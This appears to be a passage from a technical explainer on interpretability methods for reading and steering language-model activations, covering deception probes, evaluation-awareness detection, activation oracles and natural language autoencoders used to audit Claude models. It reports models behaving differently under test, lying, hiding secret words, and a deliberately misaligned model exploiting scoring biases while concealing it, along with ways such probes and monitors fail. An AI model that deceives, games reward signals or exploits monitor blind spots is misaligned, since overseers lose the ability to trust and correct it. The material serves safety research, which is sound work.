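Steering can mislead in a different way. If a third unit affected the output but was zero for every ordinary input, steering along it would change the output even though the unit normally plays no part. Steering therefore shows how a network would respond to a change, while removal tests whether it depends on what is normally there. The two tests can disagree, as they did when Ding and Zhang deleted and then shifted an answer direction. A large enough change in any direction can also disrupt a network, so both tests need random directions for comparison.

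### Erasing grammar from BERT

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) systematically tested which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words by removing those properties from its vectors. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the directions it used and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. They then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer, which had predicted 94% of words correctly before any removal.

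| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 classes | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
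| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

A probe's accuracy at finding a property didn't predict how much removing that property hurt BERT's word predictions (p = 0.87 for the rank correlation). With only six properties, the test could have detected only a very strong correlation, so the individual rows are better evidence. Probes found phrase boundaries far more often than guessing would, yet BERT predicted words just as well after they were removed. Removing the 12 parts of speech lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points more than removing random directions did. The row for grammatical relations is much less informative, because removing any 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's vectors destroys nearly all the information in them.

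These figures come from a setting in which BERT could see the word it had to predict. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, removing information about parts of speech hurt some classes of words far more than others. Accuracy fell from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. Removing information about phrase ends now lowered overall accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%.

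The test also applies only to the layer from which the information is removed. Phrase boundaries had more influence in BERT's middle layers, so the network may have finished using them by the last layer. Later layers can also rebuild what an earlier removal deleted, since the method erases only what a linear probe can find. When the researchers removed part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, with the word visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy.

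### Evaluation awareness

A model has evaluation awareness if it recognises that a prompt comes from a test rather than an ordinary user. Such a model could behave better in safety tests than in normal use. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) compared reader scores, the models' own words and the effects of steering in open models from four families.

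One reader projects the last token's vector onto a single direction. The direction comes from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator". The reader was tested on separating real chat messages from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark. At the best layer, its AUROC was above 0.7 in all six models, while random directions stayed close to 0.5.

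The real chats and the benchmark prompts also differ in topic, style and length, which may have helped the reader tell them apart. In one model, Nemotron, a version of the reader that averaged over all tokens separated the two groups in the middle layers, but with the scores reversed (AUROC of about 0.3). This reversal is hard to explain if the direction represents only evaluation.

The models rarely mentioned being tested. GPT-5.4 scored 3,000 outputs from each model on a scale from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (the model changes its answer because of the test), and at least 93.9% of each model's outputs scored 0. The rank correlation between this score and the reader's score never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models random directions reached a higher correlation. Heidari and colleagues conclude that a model's internal representation doesn't necessarily predict what it will say.

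Nonzero scores are rare, which weakens this conclusion. If a share p of the outputs scores above 0 and the nonzero scores are about equal, the rank correlation can't exceed √(3p(1 − p)), even for a perfect reader. For Nemotron, p is 0.17% and the maximum is 0.07. For Qwen3-32B, p is 5.3% and the maximum is 0.39, so the observed 0.19 is about half of the maximum. But random directions reached 0.13 in the same model, so the reader's advantage was small even allowing for this limit.

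The researchers then steered four models towards the evaluation side of the direction. The average score rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B, from starting values below 0.1. Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and sometimes produced empty replies. Steering the other way didn't consistently lower the scores, which were already close to their minimum.

The direction can therefore make some models talk about being in a test. But at full strength, the added vector was as long as the model's average activation vector. The study compared the direction with random ones when testing the reader and the correlations, but not when steering the models. The steering experiment measured only what the models wrote, not whether they became more honest or more cautious. Heidari and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hua and others in which changing the activations made a model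 act more as it would in ordinary use.

### How far deception probes generalise

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained one of the best-known deception probes in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes its design. The model processes the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. A linear probe learns to tell the two cases apart. It ignores the last five tokens, so it can't rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. The probe had an AUROC above 0.96 when models concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety tests. But it also flagged some honest replies, and later work found that such probes often flag fiction and role-play.

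Natarajan and colleagues repeated the method on Gemma 2 9B and got an average AUROC of only 0.689 over ten datasets. The probe reached 0.984 on one set of straightforward lies but 0.374 on MASK questions that pressure the model to contradict facts it has learned. Across 2,000 versions of the probe, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of layer explained only 2.7%.

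Choosing the best instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, though the researchers picked them using the test data. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations in almost every dataset therefore contain something that separates lies from honest replies, but it may differ between datasets.

A probe's success on new topics doesn't show what it has learned. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to recognize the template rather than dishonesty.

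Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied a case where wording matters even more, a dataset from the benchmark Liars' Bench in which models deny knowing the answers to hazardous questions that they have correctly answered elsewhere. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset, so it usually gave honest replies higher lie scores than lies. Of Llama's 139 lies in the dataset, 125 are denials of knowledge. Checking only whether a reply denies knowledge, without using any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916.

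To control for wording, Al Zami and colleagues kept only replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. Directions based on the difference between deceptive and honest role-play did no better than random directions on these replies.

The researchers also built a "knowledge direction" from 60 questions the model can answer and 60 that nobody can, each followed by the same scripted denial. It separated lies from identical honest denials in two models and narrowly in a third, but not in the fourth. The direction may partly reflect the type of question, since a text classifier told the two sets apart 95% of the time. None of the six detectors they tested at strict thresholds would make a good alarm, because at a false positive rate of 1% on each dataset, they all caught less than half of the lies on every model.

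Reading more layers doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained lie detectors on four models and found that only the first hidden layer they added made a crucial difference. Extra layers sometimes didn't help at all on kinds of lies absent from training.

### Whether deception directions affect behaviour

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested both reading and steering on Llama-3.1-70B. Some prompts instructed the model to deceive, and others only gave it an incentive to. Probes trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 98.0% on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89.3% on spontaneous deception.

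Steering also carried over between the two settings. Luikham steered the model away from deception in situations where it had spontaneously made something up. The direction from instructed lies made 96.6% of the replies honest, and the one from spontaneous lies 86.2%. These percentages fit 28 and 25 of 29 situations, so the sample is small. Random directions of the same strength made 35% of the replies honest on average, so the effect specific to the deception directions is considerably smaller than their percentages suggest.

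Probes for spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 93.4% on the tokens of the reply but only 53.0%, close to chance, on the last token of the prompt. Yet directions calculated from that last prompt token steered the model best. The comparison is inexact because the probes read layer 35 and the steering used layers 19 to 32. Even so, a failed probe is poor evidence that a direction has no influence on the model's behavior.

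A probe's direction can also mix parts that the model uses with parts that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a truth probe on Gemma-2-9B while the model was instructed to answer true/false questions deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into features, then ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's weights and, separately, by how strongly small changes to each affected the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

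| Features removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 16 that rank high on both lists | 13% |
| 54 that rank high on both lists | 27% |
| High only on the probe's list | 6% |
| Random | 1% |

Tiwari and colleagues selected the features on both lists for their influence on the answer, so these features were bound to do well to some extent. The gap between them and the probe-only features was also smaller on held-out data (12.2% against 8.5%). More tellingly, removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's own score about five times as much as removing the shared features did, but changed fewer answers. A reader's score can therefore change a lot without a large change in what the model does.

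Removing the features on both lists didn't make the model honest, either. In a test with 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, but accuracy stayed at or below its original 40%. The features influence the model's answers but don't control whether it lies.

### Concepts a model was told to avoid

People who try not to think of a white bear often find that the thought keeps coming back. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models. They tested 17 concepts, including white bears, knives and passwords. They gave the models a prompt such as "Describe an arctic environment" alone, with a request to include a white bear, or with an instruction not to mention one. They used linear probes to score how strongly the concept appeared in the hidden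 states.

In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over all tokens, the mean score was 0.16 for prompts that didn't mention the concept, 0.76 for requests to include it and 0.79 for instructions prohibiting it. In most other comparisons, requests to include the concept scored highest. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore don't claim that prohibiting a concept strengthens it more than mentioning it does.

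The high score under prohibition isn't surprising, because the instruction contains the words "white bear" and the first layer has barely processed them. Instructions that only described the concept, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions", still produced a score of 0.66. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B also had raised scores for such descriptions. The probe therefore isn't only matching the concept's name, but the prompt still describes the concept.

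When the prompt prohibited a concept, Llama never used the forbidden words, compared with 10% of replies when the prompt didn't mention the concept. But with the prohibition, its replies were slightly closer in meaning to the concept, by 0.012 on a similarity measure (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.021). For example, when the instruction ruled out self-harm, Llama often wrote about crisis management and safety planning.

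The instruction could have caused both the probe's scores and the change in the replies. Ramnauth and Scassellati didn't remove or steer any representations, and they describe their evidence as correlational. Removing the representation during the reply could distinguish between two roles it might play. If the model needs the representation to comply, the forbidden words should come back. If the representation pulls the reply towards related topics, that pull should disappear.

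### Choices not yet made

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a model's hidden state contains the path the model is about to reject. Each prompt describes a small network of states with random names. Actions A and B lead along separate branches to different rewards, and Gemma-4-31B answers with the letter of the action it chooses. The reader receives the activation vector z from just before the answer, along with the names of six states, and has to pick the one that comes second on the branch the model doesn't choose.

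The reader gives each name c a score

s(c) = zᵀUVᵀe(c),

where e(c) is a vector for the name, and training sets the matrices U and V. Sion fixed the method and the criterion for success before opening the test data. The reader had to be right in both versions of a world whose rejected branch had changed. For independent guesses, the chance of this is 1/36, or 2.8%. The reader succeeded on 2.0% of 293 pairs. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, but no activations, succeeded on 19.5%.

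This failure is weak evidence about Gemma, because the reader was unreliable. It represented each name by a vector that didn't change with context, and with these vectors it couldn't reliably identify even states named explicitly in the prompt.

Sion then used the vectors that Gemma produces when it reads each name in the prompt. The share of pairs with two right answers rose to about 69% in exploratory tests, but the result was just as hard to interpret. The new vectors already carry information about branches and positions, so the reader could use them instead of the model's state before the answer. The second step also had only two possible states, one on each branch. A control that identified the state on the chosen branch and then picked the other one was right on 81.8% of pairs.

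A new design closed both loopholes. The rejected branch now splits into two paths, one to a reward and one to a dead end, and the paths swap roles between paired worlds. The two worlds' texts differ only after the candidate names, so the names' vectors are identical in both. A reader that relies only on those vectors and the model's choice must give the same answer in both worlds, so it is right exactly half the time.

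| What the reader had to identify | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First state on the chosen branch, out of 12 names | 88.6% |
| Continuation of the chosen branch | 75.6% |
| Continuation of the rejected branch, identical name vectors | 52.1% (p = 0.18) |
| Continuation of the rejected branch, name vectors free to differ | 70.3% |

The first two rows show that the reader could extract related information. It found no clear trace of the rejected path when the name vectors were identical. It did much better when the vectors could differ, although a reader using only those vectors reached 44.5%. The information therefore seems to come from combining the name vectors with the state before the answer. Sion didn't test whether any of this information affects the choice, and a different reader might still find the rejected path.

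### What a positive reading supports

A positive result is evidence only of a correlation if the reader could have got it from wording, templates or the candidate answers. If the result survives controls for those shortcuts and for the reader's own learning, such as selectivity, it is evidence that the model represents the property. It is evidence that the representation affects behaviour if changing the hidden state along the same direction alters what the model does more than random changes would. A correlation can be enough for an alarm if it also holds in live traffic, but changing a model's behaviour through its activations requires a causal link.

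| Reading | What it supports | What would take it further |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech in BERT | A cause of its word predictions | Removal that also erases nonlinear traces |
| Phrase boundaries in BERT's last layer | A representation with little sign of use there | Removal from several layers at once |
| Evaluation awareness | A representation, probably mixed with other differences between prompts, and tentatively a cause of what some models write | Steering with random controls that measures honesty or refusals |
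| Spontaneous deception in Llama-3.1-70B | A cause, in a small sample | More situations and other models |
| Denials of knowledge | A correlation with wording for role-play directions, and tentatively a representation of knowledge in two or three models | Known and unknown answers to the same kinds of questions |
| Forbidden concepts | A representation of the concept, and a correlation with small changes in the reply | Removal of the concept's direction during the reply |
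| Rejected choices | A correlation at most | A new sealed test with matched worlds, followed by steering |

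## Readers that answer in free text

A reader with a fixed output set can only identify states that somebody thought to list. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or Arabic. A probe for harmful requests would have sorted these conversations into harmful and harmless, and a novelty reader might have flagged them as unusual, but neither could have shown that the model was treating the user as a native speaker of Russian. Adding that output requires labelled examples, which somebody would collect only if they already suspected the problem.

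A free-text reader is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and describes them, or answers questions about them, in sentences. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can produce 10⁵⁰ different ten-token answers. But it has also learned a great deal about the world, which makes it harder to tell whether an answer comes from the activations or from the reader's own training.

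### Training a language model to read activations

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024), in *LatentQA*, trained a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations, much as other researchers train models to answer questions about images. Before a conversation, the primary network receives an instruction, for example to sound formal or to construct a logical paradox about quantum mechanics. Since the instruction is known, it is easy to produce questions about it ("What is the assistant's tone?") and the right answers, which serve as labels. The reader receives a question and the activations from part of the conversation, which may not include the instruction, and learns to answer the question.

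Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, applied this method to much more varied training data. Their reader, the oracle, is a fine-tuned copy of the primary network. Its prompt consists of the number of the layer being read, one placeholder token for each activation vector, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the program adds each saved vector v to the oracle's own vector h at the matching placeholder, having first scaled v to the length of h:

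h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|.

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5. Adding v = (0, 20) gives (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9), and v = (0, 2) gives the same result, because both are rescaled to length 5 before being added. The oracle therefore receives the direction of v but not its length. This lets it read vectors from different layers, or the difference between two models' vectors, without separate calibration.

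The training set has about a million examples. Some are Pan and colleagues' questions, and others are yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, such as whether a film review is positive. The rest need no labels and can be made from any text. In these, the oracle receives the vectors of up to 20 consecutive tokens and has to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. Training took 10 chip-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter one.

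### How well oracles find secrets

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on the secret-keeping models of Cywiński and colleagues. In one task, versions of Gemma 2 9B had learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "moon", without using it. Given activations from a conversation in which the word didn't appear, the oracle named it 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses activations. In another task, Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction without revealing it, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52%. The oracles had to generalise considerably, because their training had included no activations from fine-tuned models.

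The researchers also gave oracles the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's on the same prompt. An auditing agent used the oracle's answers to guess what the fine-tuning had changed, and scored about 2 out of 5 on average. For a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, a score of 2 means the agent recognised that the subject was financial advice but not that anything was wrong with the advice. A specialised method did equally well, but it first needed tuning over about 100 trial runs.

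An oracle that gives the wrong word four times out of five is hard to use because its wrong answers look like its right ones. A probe at least outputs a probability with its answer. A free-text reader could output "I don't know", but this training doesn't teach it to, and Karvonen and colleagues observed that it often answers even when its confidence is low.

### Whether the answer comes from the activations

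A reader could also answer correctly without learning anything about the primary network. Since the activations usually reveal the prompt, the reader could reconstruct it and answer from its own training. If the prompt mentions the United States and the question is about the currency, any competent language model will answer "dollar".

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested this with six categories of such facts in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* A LatentQA reader for Llama 3.1 8B was right 64% of the time, and so was the same model when given only the text of the prompt. With Ministral 8B, the text alone did better (68% against 61%). The researchers then trained a separate network to reconstruct prompts from activations and gave the reconstructions to an ordinary copy of Llama, which also averaged 64%. Questions of this kind therefore can't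 show that a reader has access to anything beyond the prompt.

In a better test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the primary network on biographies of fictional people, gave it a prompt with a person's name, and asked a reader that had not been trained on the biographies about six attributes, such as country and favourite food. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the six attributes for Llama.

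| Biographies | LatentQA reader | Same model, text only |
|---|---|---|
| Attributes fit what the name suggests | 1–72% | 0–36% |
| The same attributes, shuffled among people | 0–8% | 0–3% |
| Invented names and invented attributes | 0% | 0% |

The reader did well only when the answer could be inferred from the name. In the reverse experiment, where the reader had learned the invented biographies and the primary network hadn't, the reader's answers matched the biographies in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some of these matches may be guesses, since the larger dataset used for such training had at most ten possible answers per attribute. Still, a reader that only translated the activations would not be expected to mention the foods and countries in these biographies.

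Karvonen and colleagues repeated the shuffled test with their oracles and 100 invented people. Accuracy was about 14% for the open models, where an untrained reader scored about 5%, and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. The oracles had never learned these facts and the names gave no clue, so the gain must come from the activations. The gain is small, given that the fine-tuned models themselves answered open questions about these people with over 80% accuracy. The two studies may be compatible, because an oracle might be able to identify a familiar concept, such as pizza, from the activations but be unable to produce a name it has never encountered.

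### Oracles with blind spots

Readers can also fail in the opposite way, by not reporting something that the activations contain. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B, each to keep one of five words secret (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). They trained one oracle on activations from the original model and others on activations from the secret-keeping copies. The oracle trained on the "leaf" copy became worse at detecting "leaf", although one would expect it to become especially good at this. The table shows the results for copies that readily gave hints and were trained only on the secret-word game.

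| Source of the oracle's training activations | Exact word named | Exact word or a close associate named |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Copy with a different secret | 71% | 86% |
| Copy with the same secret | 35% | 51% |

With copies trained to refuse questions about their secret, all the oracles did worse and the differences between them were smaller.

Linear probes could still identify the secret word from the secret-keeping copies' activations with over 98% accuracy. Linear probes on a late layer of the oracles were right in 90% to 100% of cases when the conversation was at all related to the secret, and in 60% to 69% when it was about something else, where chance would be 20%. The information therefore reached the oracle and was still there shortly before it produced the wrong word.

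Bersia and Gaintseva point out that the probes on the fine-tuned copies were trained and tested on the same copies, so a probe could have recognised a copy by some other trace of its fine-tuning. But probes trained on one group of copies also worked on many copies that had learned to keep the secret in a different way, so such traces are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The cause is probably the training data. Nearly every vector from the "leaf" copy may carry a trace of "leaf", but "leaf" is almost never the right answer to the training questions, so the oracle can reduce its loss by learning to ignore the trace. A test with a copy that kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret is consistent with this explanation. The "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracle did the reverse. Undoing the oracles' fine-tuning only in layers 18 to 23 restored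 the secret word's probability more than undoing it in any other group of layers. An auditor who suspects that fine-tuning has hidden something in a model should therefore prefer an oracle trained on the model from before fine-tuning, if that version is available.

### Natural language autoencoders

Another drawback of oracles is that somebody has to ask the right question, and the question may suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes readers built for Claude that work without questions. A natural language autoencoder converts an activation vector into text and then converts the text back into a vector. If the second vector is close to the first, the text must have carried much of the information in the first.

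The first half, the verbaliser, is a copy of the primary network. It receives a single activation vector h in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The second half, the reconstructor, is another copy, cut off at the layer that h came from. It processes z and outputs a vector R(z). Training minimises the average squared distance between the two vectors:

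loss = average of |h − R(z)|².

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

variance explained = 1 − loss / (average of |h − m|²),

where m is the mean of all the activation vectors. If always guessing m gives an average squared error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's is 0.15, the variance explained is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

An unprepared verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received a vector from a later layer in place of a token. The researchers therefore begin with a warm start, cutting texts off at random points and asking Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write Claude's summary when it receives the activation vector at the cut, and the reconstructor learns to produce the vector from the summary. After this warm start, reconstruction typically explains 30% to 40%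 of the variance. Claude sees only the text, so its summaries are guesses about what a model might be computing.

Reinforcement learning is then used to train the verbaliser. In the version for open models, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each vector, and the reconstructor turns each description into a vector. If three descriptions lead to squared errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. A penalty limits how far the verbaliser's writing can drift. The reconstructor meanwhile learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

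The loss doesn't require the descriptions to be readable. In early runs without a warm start, some verbalisers produced garbled text while the variance explained went up. To check for a hidden code in the later versions, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The variance explained fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mainly on the words' ordinary meaning.

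The method takes a lot of compute. Describing every token of a 10,000-token conversation at 500 tokens per vector would take 5 million tokens of output, whereas a linear probe needs one weighted sum per token. For Gemma 3 27B, reinforcement learning alone took a day and a half on 16 chips.

### Editing a description to change a rhyme

The reconstructor also makes it possible to test whether a description captures something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model usually completed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation vector at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and calculated the difference between the two reconstructed vectors:

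Δ = R(edited description) − R(original description).

They then steered the model by adding a scaled version of Δ at the line break. When the steering was strong enough, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. But steering worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines were odd; one ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole vector with the one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6. It did work on Claude Haiku 3.5, with an autoencoder for the layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning.

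Since the edited description contains the word "mouse", Δ might simply make that word more likely, whatever the model had planned. A second experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number when the user asked for an odd one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference. The model then gave odd numbers more often, with a larger effect than a random vector produced. This is better evidence that the description had captured the model's representation of the reward. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through the public version of the model.

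### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the autoencoders to audit Opus 4.6 before its release. In the conversation that switched to Russian, the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, even before the user mentioned vodka. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian. They suspected that some training examples had a prompt translated into English but a response left in the original language, and they later found such examples. This is probably the most convincing case, because the faulty examples exist whether or not the descriptions were accurate.

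In another case, a calculation tool returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool. A separate technique, which estimates how much each internal feature contributes to an output, supported this.

The audit also looked for evaluation awareness that the model didn't express. The researchers took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if at least one of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts met this criterion on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports rates of 26% for the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, 16% for a test of destructive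 actions while coding, and less than 1% for ordinary conversations.

Errors add up over the 50 descriptions. If 0.1% of descriptions wrongly mentioned a test, about 5% of transcripts could be wrongly counted as aware. The low figure for ordinary conversations shows that such errors are rarer than that on ordinary text. The method also misses cases. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, because 50 tokens cover only a small part of a long reply.

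The descriptions may express the verbaliser's awareness rather than the primary network's. SWE-bench tasks have a recognisable format, and some of the descriptions mention the benchmark by name. The verbaliser began as a copy of Opus 4.6, so it might recognise the format from the activation vector even if the primary network had not. Li and colleagues raise essentially the same objection. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reply that the verbaliser receives a single vector instead of the whole conversation, which should limit how much it can infer for itself, though they call this speculation.

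They also tested whether the measure moves in the right direction. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations tested, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. These results make the measure useful for comparing one evaluation with another, but they don't mean that Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test on 26% of the SWE-bench problems.

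### Finding a hidden motive

In another test, an AI auditor investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. The model had learned from fabricated documents that the systems used to score AI responses share biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and had learned to exploit these biases and hide that it was doing so. Without access to the training data, the auditor discovered this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder and in less than 3% with other tools.

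The verbaliser in this test started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned the contents of the fabricated documents. Its mentions of biased scoring may therefore have come partly from its own weights. An auditor would still have found the motive, but the result is weaker evidence that the activation vector contained it. The result also depended on the layer. Autoencoders trained on a layer just before the model's midpoint mentioned the scoring biases as a general phenomenon, while those trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned only individual biases.

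Like the oracles with blind spots, this reader was trained on activations from the model it was meant to expose, but its answers generally mentioned the motive more often as training went on. The blind spots may therefore arise only when the training questions never concern the secret.

### How often the descriptions are wrong

The descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model is processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and compare them with the text. Haiku judged 64% of claims about themes correct, but only 28% of claims about particular people or things and 24% of claims about details, such as quotations. The false claims were usually related to the text's subject. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, one description mentioned a chronicle that the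 text didn't name.

A claim in a description is more likely to be true if it also appears in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Removing a true claim tends to worsen the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference varies too much to settle individual cases. The researchers recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and confirming anything important by another method.

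All these error rates are for claims about the input text, which anyone can check. Claims that the model suspects a trick or is planning to deceive can't be checked against the text, and their error rate could be lower or higher. Auditors are usually most interested in these claims.

### Starting from false descriptions

A low reconstruction loss doesn't guarantee true descriptions either. Suppose the verbaliser writes "sailing" whenever the text is about dogs and "pottery" whenever it is about baking. A reconstructor that has learned this code can rebuild the vectors just as well as one that receives true descriptions. In general, any consistent swap of descriptions leaves the loss unchanged if the reconstructor learns to reverse it. As with the two reporters for the diamond in the vault, the training signal doesn't favour the honest version. Paraphrasing wouldn't expose the code, since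 a paraphrase of a false description is false in the same way. Only the warm start and the penalty on drifting from it favour true descriptions.

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, tested how strong that tie is. It compared an autoencoder trained in the usual way with one whose warm start used deliberately false summaries. For a text advertising a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the claims in descriptions of 1,000 new texts, counting a claim as plausible if it was true of the text.

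| Warm start | Variance explained, before / after reinforcement learning | Plausible claims, before / after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 61% / 70% | 21% / 7.6% |
| Deliberately false summaries | 33% / 68% | 0.08% / 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from false summaries reconstructed the vectors almost as well as the control, although 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The control's claims were also unreliable, and reinforcement learning made them worse. In Anthropic's larger autoencoders, the rate of false claims changed little during training.

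The experimenters offer two explanations. The first is that the reconstruction relies mostly on a few true statements. Even when told to make everything false, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly, and earlier research had found that the final paragraph of a description, which deals with the last token, matters far more to the reconstruction than the others. An autoencoder trained only on those final paragraphs explained 67% of the variance. The second is that the false claims vary systematically with the text, as in the example of dogs and sailing, so the reconstructor can learn to decode them. The test with final paragraphs directly supports the first explanation, while the second remains untested. Both could be true.

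Reinforcement learning removed some kinds of false content. When the experimenters added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every summary, it vanished from the descriptions within the first 100 of 780 training rounds. Because the sentence was the same for every vector, it took up space without helping the reconstructor. False claims that change with the vector can help the reconstructor, so training doesn't select against them.

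The experiment used one small, fairly old model and 20,000 documents, a fifth of the number that Anthropic used for the same model. Its figures shouldn't be applied directly to Claude, because the descriptions for Claude were much more accurate. But the autoencoder for Opus 4.6 explained less of the variance (61%) than the Qwen control (70%), which also shows that variance explained is a poor guide to whether the descriptions are true.

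### Use at Anthropic

Anthropic continues to develop these tools despite their errors, partly because newer models put less of their reasoning into text. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example, and reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore shifted from trying to explain networks completely to work that could improve safety within 18 months. As of December 2026, tools that translate activations into text are becoming the basis of monitors Anthropic runs in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.
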